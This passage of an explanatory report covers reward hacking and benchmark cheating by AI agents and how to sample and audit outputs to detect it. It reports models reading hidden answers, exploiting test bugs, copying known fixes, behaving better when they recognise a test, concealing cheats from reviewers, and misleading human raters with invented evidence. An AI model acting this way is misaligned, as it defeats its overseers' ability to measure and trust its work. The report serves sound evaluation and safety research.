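| Count as successes | about 13 hours | more than 270 hours |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR (2026). Those for GPT-5.4 are less reliable because they come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated article that relays preliminary METR results shared by an observer. The article also describes the time horizon as how long a model can operate on its own, a reading that METR explicitly rejects. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours. If the article's numbers are right, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead of it when GPT-5.4's cheats count as successes and far behind when they don't.

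The jump for GPT-5.6 Sol is so large because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A curve of this kind has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent honestly completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks. Its horizon is ten hours, and k is about 0.60. Now suppose that counting cheats as successes raises its result on the ten-hour tasks to 70% and changes nothing else. The curve becomes much flatter, with k at about 0.23, and crosses 50% only at about 370 hours. A 20-point change on one group of tasks has multiplied the horizon by 37, even though the agent never attempted a task longer than ten hours. METR warns that any measurement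 above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which is strict because an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Discarding those attempts instead left METR with no data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval around 71 hours.

Finding the cheats showed that the score was unreliable but did not give METR a trustworthy replacement. METR considered none of the three results a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

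The transcripts also showed how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. It cautions that the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

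### Answers within reach

An agent can pass the tests without altering them by finding an existing answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, agents fix past bugs in real software projects, so a fix usually exists already. Users discovered that some agents searched a project's git history, the record of changes to its code, and found information about later versions.

A copied fix works, so it passes the tests, and it may look exactly like a skilled programmer's code. Unlike an impossibly high score, it gives a reader of the final answer no reason for suspicion, because the evidence is in the agent's earlier commands. NIST doesn't estimate how much copying raised scores. An evaluator could measure this by removing the later history and running the same agents again.

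Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught search agents looking up the answers to benchmark questions online. Many of the benchmarks were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. When Scale AI blocked the site, the agents' performance fell by about 15%.

NIST does not specify whether the drop is 15 percentage points or 15% of the original score. A model that started at 60% would fall to 45% in the first case and 51% in the second. It is also unclear whether the drop applies to all questions or only to those with answers on the site. If one question in twenty had its answer there, a 15-point drop on those questions would lower the overall score by less than one point.

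Blocking a site is an imprecise way to measure cheating. It removes legitimate reading material along with the answers, which could exaggerate the effect of cheating, and it leaves copies on other sites, which could hide some of that effect. Evaluators also need to know which site to block. A list of the pages that agents visited can help them identify it, and the transcript text shows whether a visit produced an explanation or the benchmark's own answer.

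### Loopholes planted on purpose

In ordinary benchmarks, researchers know only about the cheats they have found. Roth and colleagues addressed this by planting loopholes in text games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They gave the agent access to a mock file system and wrote software that recorded each time the agent used a loophole. In some games, a hidden file contained the answer. In others, the code had a bug that let a player break the rules. Some two-player games let the agent read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

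Each model played five sequences of three consecutive games in every environment. The table shows the share of sequences in which the model used a loophole at least once, and its win rate in games where it did not cheat.

| Model | Read hidden answer | Honest win rate | Exploited bug | Honest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60% | 28% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 73% | 36% | 67% |
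| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 72% | 8% | 62% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 74% | 35% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 66% | 32% | 50% |
| Average of all 12 models | 12.7% | 61.1% | 34.8% | 55.8% |

One kind of cheating does not predict another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the hidden answer in only one of 55 sequences (1.8%), but it exploited bugs more often than Grok 4.1 Fast. Strong players cheated too. o3 had the best honest record in the hidden-answer games, yet it read the answer in 29% of sequences. Its honest win rate may overstate its ability if it tended to cheat in the games it found hardest.

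Cheating by reading the planted answer consistently raised the win rate. Exploiting some of the bugs also gave a clear advantage, but others had weak or inconsistent effects across games and models. Roth and colleagues found that models sometimes seemed not to understand how to turn an exploit into a win.

These comparisons probably understate how much some exploits help. The models chose when to cheat, and in a separate experiment most of them cheated more as the games got harder. Even within one game, many of the cheating runs may have been going badly before the model cheated, so an exploit that appears to make no difference could have rescued some of them.

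An agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same zero as one that fails without cheating, so the attempt doesn't show up in the pass rate. The zero is correct, because neither agent solved the puzzle, but a developer would want to know about the attempt, since the next version of the model may cheat more successfully.

Roth and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent cheating. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced it, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but neither instruction eliminated it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under this pressure. In runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

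A log showing that an agent used a loophole does not show why. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and the game instructions did not forbid looking around. Some of the models' written reasoning makes the intent clearer. In one Wordle transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro declines to use a bug because that would break the rules, then writes that it is looking into where the secret word is stored. An automatic check for the bug alone would have marked this as good behaviour.

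To detect cheating, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. Every pass is therefore a sign of cheating, but only because the researchers know that the honest score is zero. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

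*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) later extended the use of planted loopholes from games to realistic coding and command-line tasks. It also tested whether a warning in the prompt also prevents exploits that the warning does not cover.

### How often do models cheat now?

Training methods have increased cheating in the past. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each with an earlier version and a later one trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate was 32% to 170% higher in the later versions. The average increase was about 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. These are older models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and the later versions were also better at getting far enough in a task to cheat.

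The problem was still widespread in mid-2026. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do much better in a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan, the source of recent news reports that these models cheat less than their rivals. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) report further results from the same test.

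| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's rates therefore can't be compared directly with METR's, and the low figure for GPT-6.2 Sol does not by itself show how much OpenAI has improved since GPT-5.6 Sol. An average over scenarios can also hide a problem concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never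 in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Another test found higher cheating rates for both Claude models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark built to tempt agents into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan had measured equal rates for the two. Almost all of Fable's cheating came from two environments.

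In one environment, peralice added a sentence telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a low cheating rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary work. The research took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests running the same task with and without signs of an evaluation.

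METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI detected and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour. If later models cheat much less, METR would worry that they may have learned to avoid detection. The Gray Swan results are consistent with either real improvement or better concealment.

Working alongside other agents can also raise the cheating rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still did. The effect carried over to a new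 problem that nobody had worked on yet, where the cheating rate was 70% for agents who had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those whose earlier record had been empty. The cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far lower than the rate in a team.

Even a reader who opens the right transcripts can misjudge them. A grader correctly marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but when peralice skimmed them, the model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be wrong. The explanations used slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did. Only a line-by-line comparison of the explanations with the code revealed this.

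## Why do averages hide exploits, and how many samples must be read?

A line-by-line check like peralice's can cover only a few of a training run's outputs, so a team has to choose which ones to read. The best choice depends on why the averages didn't show the exploit. The exploit may be rare, or common on only one kind of prompt. Real improvement elsewhere may offset its harm in the average, or the exploit may raise the score.

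### Four causes of masking

The simplest reason averages hide exploits is that exploits can be rare. Suppose a model legitimately solves 650 of 1,000 programming tasks and passes five more by cheating. The pass rate rises from 65.0% to 65.5%, but with 1,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves it by about 1.5 points.

An exploit that is common on one kind of prompt can look rare overall. If a policy is trained on 50 kinds of prompt in equal numbers and cheats on half the prompts of one kind, it cheats on only 1% of all prompts. ChatGPT's goblin mentions were similarly concentrated in the Nerdy personality's responses.

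In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured this kind of concentration in training on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came from about three original tests per task, and Zhang ran about a hundred more on each to find rewarded programs that might be wrong. On 77 tasks with weak tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The failing programs looked like honest attempts, and the model had already made the same mistakes before this training.

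On new tasks, the policy trained on the original tests finished on average only 0.20 points behind one trained on the extra tests. The gap was 1.60 points on the 47 new tasks with weak tests and 0.03 points on 81 others from the same collection. However, five tasks accounted for 60% of the 1.60-point gap. That gap did not clearly recur in two other models, although the concentration of wrongly rewarded programs recurred in both.

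Even when a team measures real quality, improvement on other prompts can also hide an exploit in the average. If quality starts at 0.60 on all prompts, then rises to 0.65 on 90% of them while an exploit lowers it to 0.20 on the rest, the average still rises slightly, to 0.605.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this effect in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and gave bonus points for an irrelevant feature. The model started at 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and reached 47.4 when trained without a bonus. It reached 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with one for blessing phrases, although it learned to exploit both. Either result would look like modest progress to a team that had no run without a bonus for comparison. With a bonus for self-praise,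 the score fell to 36.1, so the harm was visible.

When an exploit raises the score, the curve keeps rising even after the exploit becomes common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Probability before training | Real quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
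| Third (exploit) | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward looks trustworthy because it ranks the two common answers correctly. A policy that always gives the first answer earns a reward of 0.62 and has a quality of 0.9. Switching to the third answer raises the reward by only 0.02 but lowers the quality to 0.4.

### Why more logging does not help

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training on an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If p is the share of answers the check accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are exploits, the average reward is p, while the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Correctness falls when

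p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as exploits make up a larger share of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained as the check accepts more answers overall. These invented figures show how the balance can shift during a run.

| Stage | Accepted, p | Exploits among accepted, q | Correct, p(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
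| Early | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Middle | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| Late | 75% | 40% | 45% |

Reward rises throughout, and exploits become more common from the start, but correctness begins to fall only after the middle stage. Moya and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a simple simulation that started with q at 30%. Correctness improved throughout the recorded run when q started at 10%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%.

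They also prove that recording more about the run cannot, in general, reveal the exploits. Two training runs can have the same starting model, check and random choices, yet every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The check returns the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and writes the same answers. The two logs therefore contain identical rewards, probabilities and gradients. An alarm that uses only the logs must go off in both runs or in neither, so it is wrong about one of them.

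The proof does not rule out alarms that use knowledge of the task. Someone who knows what a correct answer looks like can tell the two runs apart by reading the same logs.

### One exploit in a hundred outputs

Suppose honest outputs score 0 on average and exploits score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and exploits make up 1% of outputs. The exploits raise the mean by 0.01 × 3, or 0.03. With 1,000 outputs, the sampling error of the mean is also about 0.03. A team would need nearly 5,000 outputs for the shift to be twice the sampling error, and even then the shift would look like slight progress.

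If 1% of outputs are exploits, someone who reads 20 random outputs has an 18% chance of seeing at least one exploit (1 − 0.99²⁰). Reading only outputs that score above 2.5 finds many more, because 69% of exploits score that high, compared with about 0.62% of honest outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 61 of the 9,900 honest ones and 69 of the 100 exploits score above 2.5, so exploits make up about 53% of that group. Twenty outputs from it contain about eleven exploits on average.

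Only about 13 in every 1,000 outputs score above 2.5, so the team needs about 1,500 outputs to find 20 that do. The high-scoring group also leaves out 31 of the 100 exploits, and its 53% exploit rate is a poor estimate of how common exploits are overall. The team can still use that rate to calculate a minimum. Since 53% of 130 outputs is 69 exploits, at least 0.69% of the original 10,000 outputs are exploits.

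Theory also supports reading the highest-scoring samples. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that overoptimization comes mainly from a scorer's errors on high-scoring outputs, which training pushes the policy to produce. Errors on low-scoring outputs matter much less.

### When reading the top fails

The advantage of reading the top-scoring samples depends on how much the exploit raises the score. The table changes only the exploits' average score in the example.

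| Exploits' average score | Share of outputs above 2.5 that are exploits | Chance that 20 of them include an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 33% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 87% |
| 0 | 1% | 18% |
| −1 | 0.04% | 0.8% |

Reading the highest-scoring samples is more likely to reveal an exploit than reading at random only if the exploit scores higher than honest work. If it scores lower, as a failed attempt to cheat might, those samples are the least likely to contain it.

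In a 2025 study of cheating, METR looked for cheating by o3 on RE-Bench by inspecting runs with unusually high scores. It found cheating in three groups of tasks, then read every run in those groups and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't scored unusually high. On HCAST, another set of tasks, no score could exceed 1, and many tasks were simply pass or fail. Successful cheats therefore had the same score as honest successes, so METR used a language model to flag suspicious runs instead.

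The chance of finding cheating also depended on which tasks METR checked. o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs but in every run of one RE-Bench task. A reader who opened 20 random HCAST runs would have had about a 13% chance of seeing any cheating.

METR compared its two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Inspecting the high scores found three cheating runs and the language model flagged four, with two runs in common. If the methods were independent and each was equally likely to catch every cheating run, the total would be about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. This estimate is rough because the counts are very small, and the true total could be higher if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cheats.

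Even when the highest-scoring outputs include exploits, the score may not show which ones they are. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this with 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. When GPT-4 judged the text alone, its average score was 0.78 for the genuine answers and 0.34 for the exploits, so the difference was visible in the writing.

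Nor is every disappointing output at the top an exploit. Gao and colleagues give a formula for a score that is the true quality X plus independent random noise Z, both normally distributed. If both average zero, the expected quality of an output with score s is

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an output that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. A reader would find the top-scoring outputs overrated but still better than average.

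Errors that depend on quality can remove even that advantage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a scorer that makes large errors on answers of middling quality and none on the rest. Nearly every output with an extreme score is then a middling answer that the scorer overrated by chance, and the average quality of these outputs approaches that of an ordinary answer. Someone reading the highest-scoring outputs would find ordinary answers and no trick that explains their scores.

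### How many clean samples are enough?

If exploits make up a share r of outputs, the chance that n random samples contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural log of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use it when they read reports of more than 30 operations without complications.

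| Random samples with no exploit | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no exploits in 300 samples puts the exploit rate below about 1%, provided the reader would recognize an exploit. If readers notice only half of the exploits, the limit doubles to about 2%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, since a model that answers a million questions a day would produce 10,000 exploits in that time.

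Very small samples provide almost no information. Zhang had checked each task by sampling 16 programs from the untrained model. On one task, only four passed the original tests, and none of those four failed the extra tests. By Zhang's slightly more cautious calculation, the true rate of wrongly accepted programs could still have been 60%. During training, more than half of the rewarded programs on that task failed the extra tests.

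*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports an audit in which an author with graduate training in mathematics read 101 outputs that an automatic check had accepted. The author found 99 valid, a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The author found no reward hacking, though by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

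The rule also assumes independent samples. Suppose a team reads ten outputs for each of 30 prompts, and the policy either always or never cheats on a given prompt. The 300 outputs then count as only 30 independent samples, so the limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

Zhang's audit shows how much clustering by task can widen an interval. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests, using written rules that a person approved. Only 47.57% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. If the programs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 49%. Because they cluster by task, Zhang's interval runs from 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as it would be for 66 independent programs.

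Ignoring clusters can also create false differences between models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good systems attempting ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating all the tasks as independent produced a false difference in 18.8% of trials. Allowing for similarities between tasks from the same repository reduced this to 3.5%.

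Readers also shouldn't stop as soon as the result looks convincing. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits of up to 3,000 outputs and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each output. The interval contained the true rate at every point in only 53.5% of the simulations. A method designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of them but gave wider intervals. A team that prefers the simpler calculation can fix the number of samples before reading begins.

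A clean sample covers only the stage of training it came from. In the six runs where Wang and colleagues saw reward hacking, it began between steps 68 and 478, so reading 300 outputs at step 50 would have given no warning in any of them. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in successful answers. In five of the six runs, the exploit's frequency then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps.

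### Choosing what to read

A team can sample at random, take the outputs with the highest rewards, or draw a fixed number from each category of prompt.

| Sampling scheme | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random | How common a recognizable exploit is, or an upper limit if none appears | Whether there are exploits much rarer than 3 in n |
| Top reward | That an exploit with a high score exists, and how it works | How common the exploit is, or that there are no exploits with ordinary scores |
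| Per category | Where an exploit is concentrated, and roughly how common it is there | That the rate in a category is low, unless the sample from it is large |

In the earlier example of 50 kinds of prompt, where the policy cheats on half the prompts of one kind, 300 random samples contain no exploit about 5% of the time. Taking six samples from each kind also gives 300, but misses the exploit only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). The pattern is also much easier to see, because about three of the six outputs from the affected kind will be exploits, whereas in a random sample about three would be scattered among 300 outputs.

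If six outputs from a category are all clean, the exploit rate there could still be as high as 39%. Ruling out rates above 1% in every category would take 300 clean outputs from each, or 15,000 in all. The categories also have to reflect where the exploit occurs. A team that had sorted ChatGPT's responses by subject could easily have missed the link between goblins and the Nerdy personality.

Software can do some of this sorting before training. Zhang's check of 16 programs per task predicted fairly well where wrongly rewarded programs would later appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean the rankings matched exactly).

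Reading a random sample can also correct the success rate from a judge that grades every output. Suppose a judge marks 700 of 1,000 outputs as successes, and people check a random 100. They find 12 failures marked as successes and two successes marked as failures, so the judge's count is ten too high in a tenth of the data. Scaled to all 1,000 outputs, the correction is 100, which lowers the estimated success rate from 70% to 60%. Ameur and colleagues show that this kind of estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the team draws the checks at random with known probabilities.

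A common shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every model. In Ameur and colleagues' partly simulated comparison of four agents, this shortcut gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the correct ranking in 250 trials. It failed because the judge made different mistakes on different agents' work. With random checks of each agent, the average error stayed below 0.3 points.

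Checks can be concentrated where the outcome is most uncertain. Ameur and colleagues derive a rule that makes the checking rate proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the expected success rate. A group of outputs with a 50% success rate would get about 3.6 times as many checks per output as one with a 98% rate. In their simulation, however, uniform checking had only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation, so a team loses little by using the simpler uniform scheme.

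### Auditing rewarded outputs during training

Audits can also change training by penalising the exploits they catch. Moya and colleagues tried this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The automatic check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward.

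After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the exploits they caught less likely, without slowing the growth of the reward. Correctness reached 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from auditing every accepted answer. The task has a single obvious exploit, so auditing a quarter may not be enough on other tasks.

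Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that the choice of which outputs to audit matters on programming problems. They started with a model that cheated in about a quarter of its outputs, and audited a third of the programs that had passed by running each problem's full test suite. One method started with the problems on which the fewest of the model's 16 attempts had passed. Another used the same penalty but took the problems in random order.

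| Audit method | Cheating in the last ten of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Problems in random order | 36–52% |
| Individual passes at random | 46–56% |
| Problems with the fewest passes first | near zero |

The reason is that training compares each output with the others for the same problem. With K attempts, of which k pass, each pass receives a push of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

When rewards are normalized within a group of 16 attempts, a passing attempt has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if 15 pass. A cheat that is the only pass therefore has 15 times the advantage of a cheat that is one of 15 passes. Early in training, audits of problems with few passes also caught a cheat 55–63% of the time, compared with 44–46% when problems were audited in random order.

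The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of problems. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. When Li and colleagues gave caught cheats 0.5, auditing the problems with the fewest passes first worked no better than choosing problems at random. If every pass on a problem is a cheat, lowering them all to 0.5 means every attempt at that problem gets the same score, so the update does nothing. A reward of −2.5 instead pushes the model away from cheating as strongly as the original reward encouraged it. With this penalty, auditing 10% of passes still left cheating at 40–45%, while auditing 20% nearly eliminated it.

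Random audits can work if the penalty for each caught cheat is increased to account for the cheats the audit missed. Li and colleagues tried this on a second task, arithmetic puzzles. Cheating fell below 1%, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted method, because rare, very large penalties made the updates noisy. The targeted method came within about two points of a full audit with 28% as many checks.

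The auditors in both studies were programs that gave reliable verdicts quickly. One of Li and colleagues' runs on the arithmetic puzzles used 1,498 checks in 40 steps. At two minutes per output, a person would need about 50 hours to do those checks.

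## How reliable are the reviewers?

Someone who spent 50 hours on those checks would still misjudge some of the outputs. Researchers estimate how many by having two people judge the same outputs, or by testing people on outputs already known to be right or wrong.

### How often do two readers agree?

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement among researchers and hired labellers, who read a Reddit post and picked the better of two summaries. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. On pairs written by a 1.3B model that had only learned to imitate human summaries, two researchers agreed 73% of the time (standard error 4 points) and two labellers 69% (2 points). A researcher and a labeller agreed 78% of the time, so the labellers matched a researcher's choices at least as well as another researcher did.

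Labellers seem to have agreed less often about summaries from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows agreement rates, with standard errors, for pairs of summaries from the same 6.7B model.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Two labellers | A labeller and a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation only | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| Also trained by reinforcement learning | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |

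The drop between labellers is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The reward model's drop is unlikely to be chance, but the policy had trained against that reward model and may have learned to exploit its mistakes. The researchers also found it hard to compare two summaries from the same trained policy. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time on those pairs, and about 80% of the time when comparing an imitation model's summary with a human one.

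Two summaries from the same trained policy are often about equally good, and close calls lower agreement even among careful readers. If each reader independently picks the better summary with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 71% then corresponds to readers who are right 82% of the time, and 60% to readers who are right 72% of the time. But the same figures also fit readers who never make a mistake, if they always agree on clear pairs and toss a coin when the summaries are equally good. In that case, 71% agreement would mean that 42% of the pairs are clear, and 60% would mean that 20% are. So we can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether the readers are careless or many of the pairs are ties.

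In one published comparison, labellers chose between two summaries of a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress and whose mother had left when she was 14. Four preferred a summary that claimed she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not written. Three preferred a summary that was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, leaving out most of the post. The labellers may all have noticed the same faults and weighed them differently.

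When the researchers discussed a pair, their agreement rose a great deal, to about 95%. Using the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

People can also agree because they make the same mistake. If labellers all used the shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues suspected, favouring copied sentences, they would agree very well. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar preference on news articles, where labellers rated an article's first three sentences above the human-written summary. This time the researchers read a sample of the judgments to investigate.

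In 20 of 143 cases, labellers scored the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human summaries on a seven-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues found that 13 of those 20 human summaries left out a key point and 10 added information not in the article. The summaries were probably written as highlights for a news site, where readers could already see the headline. The researchers concluded that the labellers' judgments were reasonable and that the human summaries were a poor standard.

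### Wrong answers that readers accepted

Checking reviewers' judgments against known answers can expose mistakes that the reviewers share. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one 7B model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Reviewers then checked outputs from before and after this training without knowing which version had produced them.

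For the reading task, 35 people saw a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to review each program and could run it on test cases they wrote. Reviewers earned more money for correct decisions. The answers treated as correct came from people who had worked without a time limit.

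| Task, and what the model trained against | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built from judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rate at which reviewers approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 points in the first reading experiment and 18.3 points in programming. This comparison covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase does not come from the trained model failing on different questions. Across all outputs, approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. In the first reading experiment, readers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's outputs, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

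The readers put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of readers, depending on the experiment, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

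Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained version supported the wrong option with invented statistics about economic benefits, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which showed that its argument was unreliable. The trained version's arguments were more consistent, and any fallacies in them were harder to see.

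After training, the programming model made fewer of the obvious errors readers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so readers relied on testing them. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program. But it passed every test the readers wrote, while the earlier version often failed the first one.

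This happened because the readers tested programs much as the reward did. In a pilot study, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, which is why Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Readers' verdicts correlated more strongly with that reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). Two readers' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the flawed reward predicted a reader's verdict almost as well as another reader did. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

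### Time limits and truncated stories

Three minutes is very little time for this reading task. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The readers could only search for relevant sentences, so an argument that quoted a convenient sentence would do well. Wen and colleagues did not test whether people with more time or skill would resist the effect. But someone who inspects training outputs may not have more time, since spending three minutes on each of 300 outputs takes 15 hours.

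More time alone does not make reviewers reliable. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code, and other contractors then reviewed it. The median review took 50 minutes, yet two language models caught many more of the bugs than the reviewers did. The researchers attribute most of the difference to three causes, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked subject knowledge, and the tasks were hard. These contractors were representative of those who worked on ChatGPT, but not of the best reviewers available.

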